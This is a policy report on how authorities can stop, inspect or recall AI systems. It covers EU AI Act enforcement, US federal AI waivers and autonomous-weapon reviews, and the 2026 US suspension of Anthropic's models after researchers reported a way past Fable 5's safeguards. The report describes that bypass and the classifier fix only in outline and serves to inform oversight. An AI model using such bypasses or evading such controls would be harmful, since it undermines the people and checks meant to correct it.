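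Equality and data-protection bodies are general authorities here. They know discrimination or privacy law but may have nobody who can test a model. Article 77 lets them escalate a case to a market inspector, who has to organise a test if the request is valid. By contrast, California's Public Utilities Commission could treat San Francisco's protest as an ordinary comment.

### A complaint about a recruitment tool

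Suppose in 2028 a supermarket chain starts using a newly released tool that ranks job applications. Thirty women who took several years off to raise children complain to the equality body that they never get an interview. They know about the tool because the chain has to tell applicants it uses one. Each woman can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in her rejection and complain directly to the inspector. The Act sets no deadline for the chain or the inspector to answer, and thirty separate explanations might not reveal a pattern.

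The equality body asks the inspector for the tool's documents, and the inspector gets them from the provider. The documents show that the provider compared scores for men and women and found little difference, but never checked how the tool treats gaps in employment. The chain also has no assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, which the Act requires mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers.

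Because the documents do not answer the question, the equality body sends the inspector a reasoned request for a test. The inspector could run 1,000 pairs of applications through the tool, identical except that one in each pair shows a three-year gap. Suppose only the application without the gap passes the interview cut-off in 180 pairs, and only the one with the gap passes in 20. The tool would clearly be penalising gaps. Whether that is unlawful sex discrimination depends on whether women have such gaps more often than men, and on whether the chain can justify preferring recent experience. The Act requires the inspector to involve the equality body closely in the test, which helps because the equality body is better qualified than the inspector to judge this.

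The inspector now has good reason to evaluate the tool against the Act. If the provider failed to check its data properly for bias, the inspector orders the provider to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the provider does not take adequate action in time, the inspector can restrict or ban the tool in the inspector's own country. The table gives the time allowed for each step.

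| Step | Time allowed | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector supplies the documents | "Without undue delay" | The provider is slow to hand them over |
| Inspector organises the test | "Within a reasonable time" | Nobody is free or qualified to run it |
| Inspector evaluates the tool | No deadline | The inspector doubts that there is enough reason to start |
| Company comments on the proposed order | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | The company disputes the test |
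| Company carries out the order | At most 15 working days, or less under some product laws | The company makes a change that does not fix the fault |
| Other countries or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months from notification | An objection sends the case to the Commission |
| Commission decides whether the ban is justified | 6 months from notification | The company and the national inspector argue their cases |

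The EU's general law on product inspection sets the minimum time for comments. The last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days for practices that the Act prohibits.

The strict deadlines all come late in the process. Once the inspector has proposed an order, a national ban could follow in about five weeks, and it can stay in force while other countries object. But the documents, the test and the evaluation have no fixed time limits, so an understaffed inspector could take a year over them. Evidence may disappear in the meantime, because the chain only has to keep the tool's logs for six months unless another law sets a different period. A woman who complains four months after her rejection could lose the record of her ranking if the inspector takes three months to ask for it, so it would be better for the equality body to request the logs first.

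The case can also stall if the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the inspector cannot get the information it needs about that model. The inspector can then ask for it from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the same company built both the model and the recruitment tool, the AI Office takes over supervision of the provider. The national inspector can ask the Office to investigate, but the Office has four months to say whether it will. The national inspector would still supervise the supermarket chain.

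The inspector might also find that the tool complies with the Act but still puts the women's rights at risk. The inspector must then order the company to remove the risk by a deadline it sets. The Commission reviews such orders "without undue delay", again with no fixed time limit.

The equality body may be able to get the tool stopped sooner by telling the chain what the test found than by waiting for an order. Once told, the chain will find it hard to claim that it has no reason to suspect a risk, and its duty to suspend the tool applies. Ignoring that duty could cost it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Confidentiality rules may limit how much of the test the equality body can share, and the chain may deny that penalising gaps violates anyone's rights. Even so, the equality body could put real pressure on the chain to suspend the tool, although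 it can't order the suspension itself.

A company that misleads the inspector risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, a far stronger deterrent than the $7,500 a day that Cruise faced in California. But each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a welfare department that withheld documents, as Robodebt's did, might pay nothing.

### The stop button that no authority can press

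Perez argues that the Act deals with stopping AI systems in two poorly connected places. It requires each high-risk system to have a stop control for the deployer's staff to use, and it gives inspectors powers over whether the system may stay on the market. No public authority may use the control or order someone to use it, so an inspector who learns that a system is hurting people has no specific power to have it stopped the same day.

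The gap is narrower than it sounds. Inspectors address their orders to the "relevant operator", which includes deployers, and a recall can disable a system in use. Inspectors could therefore achieve the same result as pressing the button. But they would normally first have to evaluate the system, find it at fault and give the company a hearing, though they can skip the hearing in an emergency. They have no simple power to order an immediate stop while they find out what is wrong.

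The Act does give public authorities this kind of power in two special cases. When a provider tests a system in real-world conditions before selling it, an inspector can suspend or end the test after a serious incident or if the provider seems to be breaking the rules. The other case is police use of face recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect. The police usually need permission from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed by a court, and they must ask for it within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. A judge doesn't need to know how the software compares faces to decide whether a search is necessary to investigate a particular crime.

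In other situations, there is a good case for leaving the switch with the deployer. The control has to halt the system "in a safe state", and what is safe depends on where the system is running. If a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, its managers know whether enough nurses are on duty to take over, but an inspector in the capital does not. A mistaken stop can also do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the people riding it. A single order could also halt a tool at hundreds of organisations when only one has a problem.

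But the deployer often has the most to lose from stopping. Australia's Department of Human Services could have halted Robodebt at any time, yet it was the organisation most determined to continue. Deployers may also become worse at noticing faults. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people lose the skill to supervise a task once AI does it for them. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may be less able to notice what is missing from them. A deployer that lost this skill would still know its own building and staff, but it would judge the system's work less reliably.

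The right answer probably depends on what happens when the system stops. If the supermarket's tool goes down, managers can read the applications themselves, so there is little danger in letting an inspector order an immediate pause. For a hospital or an electricity grid, the law could let the inspector order the stop and leave the deployer to decide how to carry it out safely. Under a similar power in South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. It also would not help the thirty job applicants, who faced no threat to life or body.

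### Alerts and recalls for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, technical experts can raise concerns, but the Commission, a general authority, decides whether to act on them. The scientific panel of independent AI specialists advises the Commission. It can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on "systemic risk", and it must give the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then open an investigation but does not have to, and the Act sets no deadline for its decision.

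The Commission would usually start by requesting documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and bring in outside experts, including members of the panel. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, which is important because experts outside the company may see signs of danger but lack the internal test results that would confirm them.

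Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can order a recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate. A provider facing a recall without an evaluation would probably challenge it as disproportionate, so the Commission may want an evaluation anyway.

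Under Article 93 the Commission requests these measures, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process is slower than the export-control order that the United States used to suspend two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the provider knows the rules in advance.

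A provider can also offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the case, which lets the model stay in use on conditions. Many of these decisions may never reach the Commission, because companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to withhold, restrict or recall a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Perez notes that each company judges for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable.

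### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy had already shown that a general authority could stop an AI service quickly under an older law. On 30 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante enforces privacy law in every industry, and Parliament elects its members. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country.

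The order followed a data breach that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante's main objections were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no clear legal basis for using so much of it to train its models, produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages. The Garante could establish most of this by reading OpenAI's privacy policy and trying the service. It did not have to understand how the model worked or show that a particular person had been harmed.

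In April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, give a valid legal basis for doing so, let people object to the use of their data in training, and ask users their age. It had until 30 April to meet most of these conditions and until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after four weeks.

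The conditions dealt better with the legal problems than with the technical one. Nobody could fix the model within a month so that it stopped inventing facts about people. The Garante instead asked OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. A general authority could much more easily check whether OpenAI had provided a form for such requests than whether the model had become more accurate.

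In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same episode, including its failure to report the breach properly. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later. The dispute did not affect the changes OpenAI had already made to get ChatGPT back online.

Data-protection authorities keep these powers under the AI Act. If the supermarket's tool processed applicants' data unlawfully, a data-protection authority could order the chain to stop, perhaps long before the inspector finished its evaluation. But privacy law does not cover every danger from AI. It also gives the Garante less freedom to act alone against OpenAI now that the company has set up its European base in Ireland, because the Irish authority normally takes the lead on its cases. The Garante can still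 act alone in an emergency, but only for a limited time.

### The position in late 2026

The Omnibus changed how equality bodies and similar authorities obtain documents. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together. Previously, these bodies could request documents themselves and only had to inform the inspector. Now they ask the inspector, who must get the material from the company if necessary. They can ask for any information held under the Act and are no longer limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III. They can still request tests of high-risk systems only.

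This is an improvement if the inspector is well staffed, because a small equality body no longer has to argue with a large software company about what to hand over. If the inspector is slow, the equality body has lost a way to get information without it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons for each change, states that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies, so the effect of the change will vary by country.

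The Omnibus also postponed the duties on Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up their inspectors. The postponed rules include the stop control and the deployer's duty to suspend. Inspectors have had their powers since August 2026, so for more than a year they can investigate a recruitment tool but cannot enforce most of the requirements for it. They can already act against practices that the Act bans.

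A high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before the new date stays outside these rules even after that date, until its design changes significantly. The same applies to later copies of the same model. If the supermarket's tool had gone on sale in November 2027, the thirty women could not have relied on these rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

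Countries had until 2 November 2024 to list the bodies that can use Article 77. Cyprus's list includes its data-protection commissioner and its commissioner for administration and human rights, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor says it acts as the inspector for the EU's own institutions and has to publish a similar list for them. Italy gave its main inspection role to its national cybersecurity agency rather than to the Garante, the less technical body that had stopped ChatGPT.

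It is hard to tell whether the inspectors will have enough skilled staff. The Commission does not have to report on their money, equipment and personnel until August 2028, eight months after the Annex III duties begin. Once the Commission has designated EU testing centres, the inspectors can get technical advice from them. The AI Office can hire outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The World Economic Forum article warns that the Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. An engineer who has worked at an AI company may know where to look for problems, but the Office also needs people who do not share that company's assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

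The Commission's powers to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines under the Act are also new. They took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early for the Commission's first requests to show how it will use them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

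## United States federal agencies: AI officers, waivers and joint approval of weapons

Federal agencies in the United States mostly check their own AI systems, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on outside inspectors. In civilian agencies, a technical official can exempt a system from the safety rules. For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must all approve the system twice, and only someone above them can waive that review.

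Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the civilian rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, finds the two similar in some respects but describes the newer one as more flexible and driven more by individual agencies. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules on risk.

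### The chief AI officer and the governance board

Every agency must have a chief AI officer with "significant expertise in AI". The officer may already hold another post, such as chief information officer. The officer advises the head of the agency, keeps a list of the agency's AI uses, and sets up the process for identifying and monitoring the risky ones. Like the accountable officials in Australian agencies, the officer works for the organisation that wants to use the systems.

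Larger agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an official of similar rank, usually a general authority, chairs it, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members also include lawyers, budget staff, and specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights. The board brings technical and general officials together, which the German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues found helpful. But the memorandum does not require the board to vote on any particular system, so whether the deputy secretary ever sees a risky one depends on the agency.

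An official at "the lowest appropriate level" decides whether to accept a system's risks and signs an impact assessment. Preferably, this official answers for the results of the programme that uses the system. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment first, but the official can sign despite the reviewer's objections.

### Which systems the rules cover

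The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, predicting crime, and detecting fraud in government services. The list would probably cover a federal version of Amsterdam's Smart Check. Robodebt would probably fall outside the rules, as it would under the EU's Act and for much the same reason.

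An agency can argue that a listed use is not high-impact. For example, officials might claim that caseworkers use a fraud score only to choose which file to open first, so it is not a principal basis for any decision. They must submit the argument in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reject it at any time, and the agency must publish a summary.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely benefits, costs and effects on rights. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code can test the system by asking it questions and examining the answers. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public comment.

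Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. The agency can resume using the system once it has fixed the problem, but the memorandum does not say who checks the fix.

M-25-21 gives the duty to stop a system to the agency as a whole and does not say who orders the stop. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that a human reviewer may lack the information, time or support to challenge a system, so some official must have the power to suspend it. M-25-21 also states that it creates no rights for the public. Someone wrongly flagged by a federal system would need another law to challenge it, whereas anyone can ask a court to make Oakland follow its surveillance ordinance.

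### How a waiver works

Suppose an agency uses a model to choose which disability claims to investigate for fraud. When the deadline arrives, claimants still cannot appeal decisions based on the model. The agency's managers say that switching the model off would leave investigators with 40,000 unsorted files.

The chief AI officer can waive the appeal requirement for this system. To do so, the officer must assess the risks of this use and conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials but cannot delegate the decision to a subordinate.

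Within 30 days, the officer must send OMB the scope of the waiver, the reasons for it and the evidence. The agency must also publish a summary unless law or government policy prevents it. Each year the officer certifies that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. But waivers have no maximum length, so one could continue for many years. The memorandum does not give OMB an express power to overturn a waiver, and the claimants have no formal part in the decision.

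The second ground for a waiver is only partly technical. An AI expert can estimate how much slower investigations would be without the model, but whether that delay justifies denying claimants an appeal is a political question, as is the choice of threshold in Laux's card-fraud example.

### One officer with two jobs

Vought asked chief AI officers to "champion" their agencies' AI goals as well as oversee compliance with the rules. When it announced the policy, the White House (2025) blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy". An officer who refuses a waiver and shuts down a popular system may therefore look like an obstacle the policy was meant to remove. OMB, the main outside body that sees the evidence for a waiver, is also responsible for speeding up adoption.

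There are good reasons to let a specialist grant waivers. A specialist is more likely to notice when a requirement makes no sense for a particular system. The memorandum's example is a safety device that has to act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person's approval would defeat the purpose. A signed waiver with published reasons is also better than an agency quietly ignoring the rule. An officer who wants AI to succeed also has some reason to stop a bad system before it causes a scandal.

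These arguments support involving the officer in the decision, but not leaving it to the officer alone. The deputy secretary who chairs the board could co-sign each waiver. A deputy secretary can ask why claimants cannot appeal, or when they will be able to, without knowing how a fraud model works. Co-signing would take some of a busy official's time, but far less than reviewing every AI system.

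To judge whether officers are excusing too much, an auditor would need to look at waivers, reclassified systems, pilots and shut-down systems together. An agency can avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact or by running it as a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in size and length, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can. Unlike Amsterdam's pilot, a federal pilot can therefore let a system start before it meets the rules. The memorandum does not separately require agencies to publish a list of the systems they shut down.

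### Three approvals for an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updated a 2012 policy, sets the military's rules for autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

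Three officials must jointly approve an autonomous weapon before the military begins formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of them can block the weapon by refusing approval or by not acting, so the engineering officials cannot proceed without the policy under secretary, who is the closest of the group to a general authority, or the reverse.

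The first review covers the weapon's design. The officials must verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for instructions. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target.

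The second review requires evidence that all this works. The weapon must have been tested realistically, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and operators must be able to understand its controls. A system must also be in place to detect when changes in the weapon's surroundings or use could cause failures. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

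A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff helps the three officials, so the policy chief does not have to judge the test results alone. The department's chief digital and AI officer sends a representative to this group and issues guidance on testing, but has no vote on whether to approve the weapon. In civilian agencies, by contrast, the AI officer can grant a waiver without anyone else's signature.

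If the military later changes the weapon's software, mission or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Many weapons do not need these approvals. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and non-lethal systems that disable equipment without physical force. It does not apply to cyber weapons. A War on the Rocks article defends the exemptions for defensive and non-lethal weapons, arguing that militaries have used defensive systems for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe.

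The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to defend as AI improves. Software can find possible targets, rank them and recommend when to fire, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets. An operator with a few seconds to accept or reject each recommendation may not add much judgment, because people readily defer to machines. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software leading to an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

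The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the joint review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver. The table compares these waivers with civilian ones.

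| | Civilian high-impact AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | The deputy secretary of defense, at the request of one of the officials who share the approvals |
| On what grounds | Meeting the rule would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
| Who must be told | OMB within 30 days, and usually the public | Congress's defence committees within 30 days |
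| How long it lasts | Until the officer revokes it, with a yearly check | No fixed limit, but Congress must be told the expected duration |

The grounds for a weapons waiver are vaguer, but an official who wants one must persuade someone more senior. The committees that receive the notice are also outside the executive branch, unlike OMB. They cannot cancel a waiver themselves, but they can question officials about it and propose limits in the next defence bill.

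### What is known about the reviews

The public record does not show whether joint sign-off has ever stopped a weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did. The title of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests that the Pentagon told reporters little when they asked again after the 2023 update. Congress now requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any legal reviews.

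In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, few of its AI systems would have needed joint approval. But the same report describes new targeting guidance, approved in April without public disclosure, which anticipates that AI will start actions while people monitor it. It says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Many more systems could therefore soon need joint approval.

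An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, raises doubts about the information senior officials would receive. The GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in real operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

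These principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials cannot represent 300 projects. The staffing figures are more worrying, because three under secretaries and a general can insist on good evidence but rely on others to produce it. The Pentagon allowed its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled by February 2026, and the GAO thought the rest were unlikely to be filled. Officials on the projects said that better access to people who knew the guidelines would help.

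### Pressure to approve weapons faster

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by October. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops by mistake, and questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. He also warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily introduced systems, and that the United States could lose access to allies' bases or airspace because of an accident.

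Trump's order also affects who can stop a military AI system. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to write contracts that forbid suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation because a company changes its mind. It also means that a supplier's engineers who discover a dangerous fault cannot switch the system off until the government agrees.

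The Pentagon has already made it harder for officials to refuse requests to use counter-drone weapons. According to its announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must give written reasons to a task force. If officials have not answered after 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. M-25-21 requires a written justification from the official who excuses a system from the rules, whereas this policy requires one from the official who refuses a request. That could expose lazy or needless refusals, and a base under drone attack cannot wait months for paperwork. But an official who is uneasy about incomplete test results may find it easier to approve a request than to justify a refusal.

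Directive 3000.09 could come under similar pressure. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new autonomous warfare command and a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If the new version of the directive keeps joint sign-off but widens the exemptions or allows waivers freely, the three officials will be able to veto fewer weapons.

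### A proposal to notify legislatures within 72 hours

The directive excludes cyber weapons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that legislatures help fill this gap. The proposal covers offensive systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure such as power or water. It does not cover purely defensive tools.

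Within 72 hours of authorising such a system, a government would have to notify a legislative committee that can receive secret information. It would have to state the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had weighed the likely harm against the military benefit. The committee would later publish a censored summary.

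Committee members could privately question the technical staff who reviewed the system. Malik and colleagues argue that a government can easily write a misleading notice, but its staff would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the notice acts as a fire alarm and the questioning as a police patrol. Such questioning is a promising way for politicians to use specialist knowledge they lack, although the researchers know of no direct test of it for secret operations.

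The main obstacle is that committees with access to secrets usually cannot involve themselves in current operations. The researchers compared oversight laws in six democracies and concluded that at most one country's oversight body could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. Australia's cannot review particular operations, and France's cannot see current ones or the government's instructions about them. Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and India's has no legal right to secret briefings.

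The exception is the congressional intelligence committees, and only for covert action under intelligence law. When the military runs a cyber operation under its own authority, it informs a different set of committees in a quarterly briefing. Yet the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture a particular person. So Congress could adopt the proposal largely by replacing the quarterly cyber briefing with a notice for each deployment.

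The researchers interpreted the laws themselves and also had a language model do so in three separate runs. All three runs reached the same main conclusion, but the researchers acknowledge that this is no substitute for a second human reader. Their historical cases are less persuasive. Of the three cyber operations they examine, one was Russian and another Chinese, and a notification law would do little in a country whose legislature cannot challenge its government. The best example is Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which they say began before any congressional committee had heard about it.

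For countries that bar their committees from current operations, Malik and colleagues suggest building on Canada's rule. A Canadian minister can block a review that would harm an ongoing operation, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would add the 72-hour notice, so that a record exists outside the government even while the review waits. They would also tie the deadline to the decision to deploy, so that a government could not avoid the duty by never completing its internal findings. The committee would still have no power to stop the operation, and some cyberattacks could be over before the notice arrived.

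## The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and delay of OpenAI's

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed under protest. Officials used export controls against Anthropic and voluntary agreements with OpenAI. They had no published rules for these interventions, whereas the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons under a published directive.

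### Executive Order 14409

A draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review new frontier models, but the White House postponed it in May. The order President Trump signed on 2 June allows at most 30 days, and companies can choose whether to take part. It focuses mainly on cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders trying to repair them and attackers trying to break in.

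*Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, instructs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help the government choose those partners. The release to partners is limited, and the public may not get the model until much later.

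The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also does not change the powers that departments already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

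Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

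The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but at first it received only spoken evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the information came from a report by Amazon researchers. The directive remains unpublished, and Perez notes that the government has not stated a legal basis for it.

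Anthropic obeyed but objected. It argued that the weakness was narrow and did not give access to the model's most dangerous abilities. In its own tests, several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Nobody had shown Anthropic a case in which bypassing the safeguards had led to harm. The company also thought that no developer could yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

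These objections are plausible, but almost all the public evidence for them comes from Anthropic. There was also a reasonable case for suspending the models for a few days to check the reported weakness. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. On the evening of 12 June, officials could not be certain that the weakness was as narrow as the company believed. The suspension lasted nineteen days, and the government has never explained publicly why it needed that long.

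Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. The safeguards could fail whatever the user's nationality, yet under the directive an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was little reason to take Mythos 5 away from American defenders. They lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. They would make the next order less disruptive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect a lot of personal information to run them.

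### Who decided that the models could return

Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

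The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to a notice from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other partners.

The Commerce Department thus formally decided that the fix was good enough. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, had examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear what the new classifier had to achieve before the models could return. Neither the department nor CAISI published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tests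 influenced the decision.

Perez gives officials some credit for restoring access in steps, based on evidence, which few laws on stopping AI provide for. But users and customers could not see the conditions in advance. Italy's data-protection authority, by contrast, had published its conditions for ChatGPT's return.

Anthropic also announced several commitments to the government on the day the controls ended. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign engineers to help with the tests. It will also tell the government about serious weaknesses and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended existing cooperation, and there is no public evidence showing whether officials demanded them as a condition of lifting the controls.

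The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed method for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores each weakness on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's account of the June report is correct, the reported weakness would have scored low on the first two.

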